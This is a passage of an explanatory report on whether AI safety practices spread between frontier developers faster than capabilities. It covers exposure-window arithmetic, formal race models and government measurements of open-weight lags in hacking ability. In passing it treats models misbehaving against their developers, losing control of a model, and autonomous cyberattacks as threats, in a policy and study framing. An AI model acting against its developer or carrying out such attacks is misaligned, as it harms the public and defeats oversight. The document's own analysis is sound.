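# Whether Frontier AI Capability Spreads Faster Than Safety Practices, and What That Means for a Race to the Top

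## What a race to the top in AI safety means

In AI safety, a race to the top is the theory that a commercially competitive developer with good safety practices leads its rivals to adopt them too. The phrase is most closely associated with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The theory matters because AI companies have so far chosen most of their own safety practices. If good practices reliably spread from one company to the rest, the industry can become safer without waiting for legislation, but if they spread too slowly or not at all, one careful company changes little beyond its own models.

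### Who builds the models

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the usual examples. The leader on a given capability or practice is the first developer to reach or adopt it, and a follower is any developer that does so later. Companies often swap these positions, and one may lead on coding ability while following on security.

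Many frontier models run only on servers that the developer controls, and customers pay for access. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training produces), then run and modify the model. This matters for safety because much of the protection around a model is separate from the parameters. A company that serves its own model can screen requests, watch for suspicious accounts and cut off abusers. Once it releases the weights, it cannot do any of this for downloaded copies, and it cannot recall them.

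### What counts as a safety practice

The broadest practice is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

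Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model passes a certain capability level, the company applies a stricter set of protections, which it called an AI Safety Level. Amodei explained the levels in late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. A chess computer would be at level 1 because it can only play chess, and that year's chatbots were at level 2. Level 3 begins when a model could make non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, noticeably more capable of causing mass harm, and level 4 when it could do the same for a state that already has expertise. He said the conditional form was meant to avoid heavy burdens on models that are not yet dangerous while still allowing a strong response once they are.

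Frameworks depend on dangerous-capability tests to determine whether a model has reached a threshold. These tests check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out AI research on its own. In external testing, people outside the company run these tests. Amodei named the American and British AI Safety Institutes, both government bodies, among Anthropic's testers.

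Safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a deployed model. They include refusals, monitoring, restricted access and classifiers, which are programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Security means protecting a model's weights from theft. Disclosure means telling the public what a company has found and done. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the protections in place.

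These practices differ greatly in what they require, so anyone who claims that safety practices spread has to say which ones. A framework is a document, but a good classifier needs engineering work for as long as the model is on sale. The best security may be beyond any company. Anthropic (2026), in a post announcing the third version of its policy, cited a RAND report that calls its own highest security standard "currently not possible".

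### The theory in its holders' words

Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" as the fourth of the company's values. The explanation below it describes a dynamic in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". In the 2026 post, Anthropic defined the race as one in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards", and said it had hoped the first Responsible Scaling Policy would encourage others to write similar ones.

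Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gave a research reason for a company that worries about AI to build frontier models. Some safety problems may appear only in models near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need such models to study. The race to the top adds influence over competitors as a second reason.

Amodei traced that reason to his departure from OpenAI. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that arguing with someone else's vision of how to build AI is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and run "a clean experiment". If the new company attracts staff, follows practices that people find reasonable and holds its place in the market, he said, "people will copy it".

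A race to the top starts with a careful company staying competitive, since rivals can easily ignore one that is losing. Various groups then start to reward the company for its care. Amodei's best example concerns staff. Anthropic had an early team working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, when the work had no commercial use, and this appealed to job candidates. He asked those who joined to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic, and soon, he said, interpretability teams appeared elsewhere. Customers and the public can apply similar pressure, because no company wants to look irresponsible. Regulators later turn a practice that already works into a rule. Once rivals catch up, the leader loses its advantage and must find a new practice to compete on, which is supposed to keep safety practices improving.

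Amodei gave two more cases. One was constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles, which he thought had much in common with the Model Spec that OpenAI later published. The other was Anthropic's safety framework, and the company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. The framework case is the best supported of them all because the documents are public and dated. But all these accounts rely on Anthropic, which gets the credit, to explain why rivals copied it, and a rival may have had reasons of its own.

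In a newer case, from September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but committed xAI to nothing specific. Altman's promise is quick imitation, but it does not show that OpenAI has given evaluators access.

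### The race to the bottom

Anthropic presents its theory as the opposite of a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts back on safety work for fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. Amodei says it doesn't matter who wins a race to the bottom "because we all lose".

Economists and political scientists call this a collective-action problem. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a formal model of it by Wioletta Dziuda, of the University of Chicago's Harris School, and her co-authors. In the model, coming first brings an enormous reward. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety, so the technology arrives sooner and harm becomes more likely. Every firm might prefer a slower and safer race, but a firm that slowed down alone would be less likely to come first. The result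 presumably weakens if the reward is smaller than the model assumes.

Will Rinehart (2026) takes nearly the opposite view in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*. He argues that competition to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, meaning techniques that make a model do what people intend.

Both may be right about different practices. A customer notices when a model is unreliable and will pay for a better one, but gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from designing a pathogen, and may find it a nuisance. Amodei has described how hard it is to get a model to refuse to help make smallpox while still helping with a graduate virology class. Competition is therefore likely to spread reliability more readily than protections for third parties, which matter most for catastrophic risk.

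Another worry is that a leading lab makes the race worse by competing in it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that safety-motivated research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the matter a balancing act. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. The chipmaker Nvidia disputes what counts as a race to the top. When Amodei called for more regulation, Nvidia told Fortune (2025) that lobbying for "regulatory capture against open source" was not a race to the top and would make AI less safe. Nvidia sees open models as a route to safety because thousands of outside developers can work on them.

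### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the race to the top are often arguing about different claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Some mean only that safety practices spread from one developer to another. Others mean that the practices spread to every developer that matters, or that they spread in time.

To show that practices spread, a single good case is enough, and the safety frameworks of 2023 and after look like one.

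Showing that safety practices reach every developer that matters requires a full list of the developers that could do harm. Amodei doubts that imitation reaches all of them. In the same 2024 interview, he said that for some dangers it does not help if three companies out of five are safe and the other two are not. For example, a person who wants help making a biological weapon can try many models and needs only one capable model without a filter. If four out of five companies install the filter, the industry's average will be high, but the attacker's chances may hardly change. When the danger is instead that a company's own model will misbehave, each additional company that takes care removes some of the risk. Which developers belong on the list also depends on the danger. For a bioweapons filter, the list covers developers whose models could give real help, including any that release open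 weights, but not yet those whose models are too weak.

Timing is harder to establish because it requires two dates for each follower, when its models became dangerous and when its protection took effect. Suppose the leader introduces a filter when its models become dangerous, and a rival copies the filter a year later. If the rival's models trail the leader's by two years, the filter is in place a year before it is needed. If they trail by four months, the rival's users have access to a dangerous model with no filter for eight months. In describing its hopes, Anthropic said it expected policies like its own to become industry standards "over time", but it gave no deadline.

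Amodei's 2026 call to slow down is also about timing. He wants capabilities paced "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", because he worries that the industry as a whole will advance faster than safety science. A different timing problem is that a safeguard can work well at the leading developer and still be missing at the follower that needs it next.

### The adoption problem

Steven Adler led the testing of dangerous capabilities at OpenAI, according to his Lawfare author page. In April 2025, he advised readers of his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, not to rely on a race to the top. He accepts that competition produces some safety improvements, since customers complain about untrustworthy models and companies hurry to fix them. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Getting all relevant developers to adopt safe enough practices remains unsolved,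 and he calls this the adoption problem. His main example is Meta, which published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic.

Adler proposes pairing the race with an effort to "lift up the floor", meaning minimum safety practices that every frontier developer must follow. He says that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has never claimed that a race to the top is sufficient. Some media coverage gives the impression that it has, and he suspects this is because the company has no equally catchy phrase for the need for regulation.

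Anthropic's record mostly supports him. In 2024, Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the public should not trust AI companies to keep to voluntary plans on their own, and he asked for a uniform standard. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wanted mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block their release. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Anthropic has also conceded that the protections it once planned for its highest levels might be impossible without collective action. In the same revision, it loosened its pledge to pause, and GovAI feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

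A legal minimum would apply even to companies that feel no pressure from customers or recruits. The race would still be useful, because a legislature can more easily require a practice that some company has already shown to be workable. Anthropic says that voluntary frameworks helped to inform early AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Amodei has warned that a badly aimed rule, one that requires excessive paperwork for plainly harmless models, could permanently turn opinion against regulation. Laws also take time, so he wants companies to set standards together in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

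Rivals keep improving their models while they decide whether to copy a safeguard and while a legislature debates whether to require it. For both imitation and legislation, the question is therefore whether the capability or the safeguard reaches the next developer first.

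## When the two speeds decide the outcome

Whether a safeguard reaches followers in time depends both on how fast capabilities and safety practices spread and on how early the leader acts. A company that protects its models a year before they become dangerous gives its followers an extra year to adopt the same protections.

### The exposure window

Start the clock when the leader first reaches a dangerous capability, and count in months. Three numbers then describe what happens:

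- a is the date on which the leader puts its safeguard in force. It is negative if the leader acts before its own model becomes dangerous.
- C is the capability lag, the time until a follower reaches the same capability.
- S is the adoption lag, the time between the leader putting the safeguard in force and the follower doing the same.

The follower's models become dangerous at C, and its protection begins at a + S. The exposure window W, during which the follower has the capability but not the safeguard, is the difference between the two:

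W = a + S − C

If *W* is zero or negative, the safeguard arrives first and the follower has no exposure. If *a* is positive, the leader has its own window of exposure, which lasts *a* months.

The lag ratio, S/C, is the adoption lag divided by the capability lag, and it leaves out a. A ratio above 1 means that the practice spreads more slowly than the capability. If the leader acts on the day its model becomes dangerous, a is zero and W is S − C. In that case, there is exposure whenever the ratio is above 1 and none otherwise.

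For any other a, the break-even ratio is 1 − a/C. If the capability lag is 4 months and the leader acted 10 months early, the follower has no exposure until the ratio exceeds 3.5. A late leader lowers the break-even ratio. If the leader acts 6 months after its model becomes dangerous and the capability lag is 10 months, a follower that copies the safeguard in 8 months has a seemingly reassuring ratio of 0.8 but is still exposed for 4 months.

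The ratio also doesn't show how long the exposure lasts. When a is zero, lags of 2 months and 1 month give the same ratio as lags of 24 months and 12 months, but the exposure lasts one month in the first case and a year in the second.

An example with more realistic numbers has a capability lag of 4 months and an adoption lag of 17 months. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, while the 4-month lag represents a different developer that trails the frontier closely. No single company has both lags, and publishing a framework is only a proxy for having a working safeguard.

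| Case | a | C | S | S/C | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader acts when its model becomes dangerous | 0 | 4 | 17 | 4.25 | 13 months |
| Leader acts 10 months early | −10 | 4 | 17 | 4.25 | 3 months |
| Follower never adopts | 0 | 4 | no end | no end | unlimited |

Acting 10 months early removes most of the window without changing the ratio. The leader would have to act 13 months early to remove all of it. If the follower never adopts the safeguard, the leader can't close the window by acting early, and the exposure lasts until the follower withdraws the model or people find another defence against the harm. An open-weight release can also cause lasting exposure, even if the developer later adopts a strict policy, because nobody can recall the weights.

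The follower's two dates are enough to calculate the window, but the longer formula separates its causes. Introducing the safeguard a month earlier, shortening the adoption lag by a month and lengthening the capability lag by a month all reduce the window equally, but the leader directly controls only the first.

A leader might also slow its own progress, but this shortens the window only if it delays the follower too, perhaps because the follower learns from the leader's models or feels less pressure to keep up. Suppose the leader reaches the dangerous capability three months later than planned but finishes its safeguard on the original date, and the follower keeps to its own schedule. Both a and C are counted from the date the leader reaches the capability, so both fall by three months and W does not change.

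When to count a capability as reached depends on the danger. Members of the public need access to a model to misuse it, so that risk begins when the developer releases it. Theft of the weights, or a model acting against its developer's wishes, can cause harm before any release. Those risks begin when the model first exists inside the company, which outsiders may not learn until much later.

### The worst developer or the average one

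W describes one follower. With several followers, the way to combine their windows depends on how the harm comes about.

Suppose four of five developers have no exposure and the fifth has an exposure window of 13 months. The average window is 2.6 months, which is a reasonable summary for a harm that grows with ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, if all five have equally many users. If the exposed developer has only 2 percent of the users, the average weighted by users drops to about a week. For bioweapons, an attacker needs only one unprotected model, so the window is the full 13 months however small the developer is. The attacker's window can also be longer than any single developer's. If one developer is exposed from month 4 to month 10 and another from month 10 to month 17, an attacker who switches between them has 13 months.

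Economists call the bioweapon case a weakest-link problem because the least careful participant determines everyone's safety. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this problem formally. Each developer chooses how much to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the market, but catastrophe follows if any developer passes a danger threshold whose position nobody knows. A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival loses market strength without becoming safer, so it does better to relax its restrictions. In equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing course alone, all developers therefore have the same restrictions. How loose those restrictions are depends only on the preferences of the most reckless developer.

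That result is bleak for a race to the top, but it assumes that a careful company's caution protects nobody as long as a careless company remains. The assumption fails when the danger is that a company's own model misbehaves, and many real dangers fall between these two cases. For example, an expert attacker will search for the weakest model, but an impulsive one may give up after the first refusal.

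### A safeguard that works and lasts

A copied safeguard works only as well as the original. If the leader's filter misses half of all dangerous requests, a rival that copies it at once has no exposure window, but its model still answers that half.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a larger example, in which three labs race from a model that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan borrowed both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate. Each lab uses 5 percent of its computing power for safety research. If a rule raised that share to 25 percent, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent, even though every lab would have adopted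 the practice in full. If all three labs slowed to the pace that served them best as a group, the risk would fall to 4.1 percent.

So it makes sense to ask how much harm the leader's safety practice prevents before measuring how fast rivals copy it. For some dangers, the practice may prevent less harm than hoped even at the leading company, as Anthropic conceded about its highest security standard.

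A safeguard also has to stay in force. The formula counts exposure only until the follower first adopts the safeguard, but companies can later drop it. If the follower in the illustration adopts the safeguard in month 17, drops it in month 24 and restores it in month 30, its total exposure is 19 months instead of 13. The leader can also backtrack, and followers may then copy the retreat. GovAI raised this worry when Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause.

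### Models of the race

So far we have treated the two lags as fixed numbers. But companies choose how fast to build and how much to spend on safety, and each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Researchers have studied this with formal models of a race.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

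A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose there are n teams and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount. For each unit of safety it gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team settles on

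s = μ/(en)

or on total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Two teams with μ = 1 and complete enmity choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent.

When all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level s depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is only 0.2.

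The lead here is measured in capability rather than months, but the result suggests that a short capability lag is harmful both because followers reach the dangerous capability sooner and because the leader has less room to take precautions.

In the model, more information about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. With two teams, μ = 2 and complete enmity, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33 percent when each team knows only its own capability and about 42 percent when everyone knows every team's capability.

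*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) sets out the University of Chicago model, in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In the model, extra competitors push firms towards speed and away from safety, which makes AGI more likely to end in what the paper calls doom. This happens even if newcomers bring no extra resources and the same total is divided among more firms.

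They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago News quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that a company gains no protection by waiting if ruin is equally likely whoever comes first.

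Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the same critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each then has enough to invest in safety as well as speed. Restrictions on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry.

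Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous depends on the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same in most cases. But Polborn, who worked on the Chicago model, found the opposite in his own earlier model. There, two rivals are usually the worst case, because a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins when there are many competitors. The number of developers is therefore a poor guide to how well safety practices will hold up.

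### Why slowing down can slow a rival

A race to the top works only if a careful company can change what its rivals do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this is sometimes possible. If one firm credibly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This is probably because a firm whose rival slows down can give up some speed without becoming more likely to lose, and can spend the savings on safety. It also has less to fear from losing when the probable winner is careful.

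Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements between teams only in passing, but a calculation with their payoffs shows how a one-sided commitment could work. Suppose two teams' capabilities are public, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. Without a commitment, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader commits to total safety, the runner-up can win with any safety level below 0.9. It stays just under that level because it wants its own AI to work, so the chance of disaster falls to about 10 percent. The runner-up's expected payoff rises from 0.1 to about 0.9, and the leader's rises from 0.2 to about 0.45 even though it loses the race.

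The leader's commitment must be binding. Otherwise the leader could retake first place by cutting safety slightly, the runner-up would do the same in response, and both would gradually return to 0.2. The leader must also care about more than winning, because under complete enmity it places no value on a rival's success and would never make the commitment. In this example the careful company comes second, which fits poorly with a theory that depends on that company staying competitive.

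In Polborn's weakest-link model, several levels of restriction can be stable, including the most reckless one. Developers who all choose at once might settle on a bad level, but if they choose in turn, they settle on the safest stable one. A leader that publicly goes first could help the industry reach that level without losing its lead. It could not move the industry to a safer level than that, because the most reckless developer still determines which levels are stable.

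Gan is less hopeful about restraint by one company. In the three-lab scenario, if one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. Rivals may not slow at all, depending on how the commercial prize is divided. A leader that delays its capability by six months may delay a follower by only two, which shortens the follower's exposure window by only two months.

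Under a common rule, the labs in Gan's scenario take 69 months to reach the end point instead of 18. They race because each wants the commercial prize for arriving early and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger from its own research, so in the model all of them would slow to the common pace without any rule. A narrow lead is dangerous because a rival can overturn it by cutting corners, but under full sharing there is no lead to win. Gan notes that real open releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals.

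All these models leave out how companies react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment in response to each other. A safety threshold rises steadily, and whenever the more capable firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. In the paper's "pacing profile", a firm that is behind races to catch up. The firm ahead races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up.

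If the disaster risk is low, pacing cannot last and the firms race. At intermediate risk, either pacing or racing can be stable, so which one occurs may depend on expectations. At high risk, pacing is stable, but always racing at full speed is not. Faster safety progress and greater patience also favour pacing, but the firms may still race even if safety progress nearly matches their top speed.

Fudenberg and Koh also depart from the older model's conclusion about information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a cheating firm can build a long lead before its rival notices. In the older model, each team chooses its safety level once, so learning about a rival can only change how much risk the team takes. When firms can respond over time, they also need information to check that their rivals are holding back. A voluntary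 slowdown among AI companies would be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, since each company would have to keep deciding whether to continue the slowdown.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and their choices depended on what their opponent had done before. Caution and recklessness can therefore both spread by example. Participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which is worrying because followers' adoption determines the exposure window. The participants were playing a simplified game, so their choices are weak evidence about what a company's board would do.

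### Where the industry differs from the models

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when one team wins, and that only the winner's safety level matters. So far, AI companies have sold competing products, and the lead has changed hands many times. A company that comes second loses less than it would in the model, so companies have less reason to cut corners. But those that fall behind also stay in the market, so their safety still matters. The assumption would fit much better if one company someday got so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

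Fudenberg and Koh point out that both this race and the Chicago one are static, meaning that firms choose only once. Real companies revise their policies every few months and watch what others do. A race to the top depends on these repeated responses, so a static model can fail to capture how it works or how it breaks down when a company reverses course.

Another assumption in the models is that safety only reduces speed or competitive strength. This is roughly right for a bioweapons filter but wrong for reliability, which customers pay for. The pessimistic results therefore apply best to protections for third parties.

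In these models, a disaster usually hurts every company, whoever caused it. A smaller accident would mostly hurt the company responsible, through lawsuits and lost customers, so each company has a stronger reason to be careful than in the models. The reason to prevent a catastrophe that hurt everyone would be as weak as in the models.

The models' largest omission for the question of timing is imitation. In the older race model, each team picks its own safety level, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves at a fixed rate for everyone. Neither model includes a follower that copies a leader's safeguard at lower cost. Such copying could shorten the adoption lag even when the follower has little reason to develop its own safeguards. The models can help explain why a company would delay a safeguard, but only dated records of what companies built and adopted can show how long it waited.

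## Measuring how fast frontier capability spreads

Measuring a capability lag requires deciding which capability to track, which developer is the leader, which developers count as followers, and how close a follower must come before it has caught up. Most published estimates for 2026 range from about four to eight months, and these decisions explain much of the difference.

### Choosing what to compare

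The capability measured should be the one that could cause the harm, because a model can nearly match the frontier in mathematics while trailing far behind it at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. A general index is easier to find, since it combines tests that developers and researchers already run, but its combined score may not show such a gap.

The leader is usually the company with the best released model, and most published lags measure the time between one model's release and another's. These lags are therefore more useful for assessing misuse by the public than theft of model weights.

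Most studies measure how quickly open-weight models catch up with the frontier, because anyone can run these models without monitoring. Closed rivals matter just as much if the worry is that a company's own model will misbehave. A narrower group of models can run at home on a consumer graphics card. According to *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research organisation Epoch AI, these models match frontier performance within a year.

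The lag can also be measured backward or forward in time, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A backward-looking lag is the time since the frontier reached the follower's current performance. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Published figures are usually backward-looking, because a forward-looking figure is a forecast.

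In the exposure formula, C is specific to one dangerous level of capability, and nobody can know it until a follower reaches that level. An estimate from past data is a fair substitute while progress is steady, but a poor one just after the leader has made a large jump, because followers may take longer than usual to match it.

### Epoch's general measure

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The calculation goes as follows:

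1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, find the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Compare it with every model that has held the overall record.
3. Find the most recent date on which the record holder was not significantly better than the open-weight model.
4. Count the days since that date, then average the counts for all the days in the period.

The word "significantly" matters because the scores are uncertain. Epoch measures this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from its benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every model's score. Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with a past leader if it scores higher than that leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

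This rule favors followers, because a leader can come out ahead in 94 percent of the recalculations and still count as matched. Noisier data also tend to shorten the lag, because random variation puts the weaker model ahead more often. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to exceed the leader's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

Under the stricter rule, a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. On 19 April 2026, the best open-weight model in Epoch's table was GLM-5.1, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with a score of 149.94. The frontier had first passed that score more than eight months earlier with GPT-5, which scored 150.00, so the lag was more than eight months. The next day, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.60. The frontier had first passed that score in November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3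 Pro, so the lag fell to five months.

The length of the exposure window depends on where the dangerous level lies. If that level had been GPT-5's score, the open-weight lag would have been 8.4 months, because Kimi K2.6 was the first open-weight model in the table to reach it. If it had been 151.60, the lag to the same release would have been five months. Frontier capability rises in steps, so a threshold just above one step can have a much shorter lag than one just below it.

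Epoch also reports that the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the frontier gains 8 points in about seven months, which is closer to the strict result than to the generous one.

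An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The rise from three to four months is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the later period covers only five months and a handful of open-weight releases. One release a few weeks earlier or later could have moved the average noticeably.

Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results arrive, which affects comparisons between the two studies. OpenAI's earlier model o3 is about 6 points behind GPT-5 in the 2025 data but less than 3 points behind in the 2026 data. Any comparison of two models should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

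### Lags in cyber capability

Government institutes have measured the lag for hacking, where the potential harm is more specific. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, released its first public estimate in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

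In one of its two kinds of test, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, placed V4-Pro lower, somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put it up to eight months behind.

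AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish without help. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release.

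The lag was therefore longer for sustained attacks than for isolated skills. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. But the ranges are closer than tests of isolated skills to what an autonomous attack would require.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimate gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

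CAISI borrowed its method from school testing, where examiners use pupils' answers to estimate both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version, model i has an ability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. CAISI plots the best models' scores against their release dates, fits a trend line for each country, and reads the lag from the chart.

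CAISI's next report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model's overall capabilities resembled those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, while its cyber capabilities resembled those of Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The dangerous cyber capabilities had thus spread faster than capabilities overall. An analyst who used the overall lag for a cyber threat would have overestimated defenders' preparation time by two months.

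Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was uneven in the opposite direction. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the leading models at hacking. In tests on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

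Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability relied on a single benchmark, so a lag calculated from it would have been very uncertain.

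The latest estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), which used a version of Epoch's index built for cyber skills. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was released in August and matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Open-weight model | What the evaluator measured | Evaluator | Lag in months |
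|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January–May 2026 | General index | Epoch AI | 4 (6 under the strict rule) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | CAISI | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber capability | CAISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | AISI | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | AISI | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | Barry | 6–7 |

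### Why the figures differ

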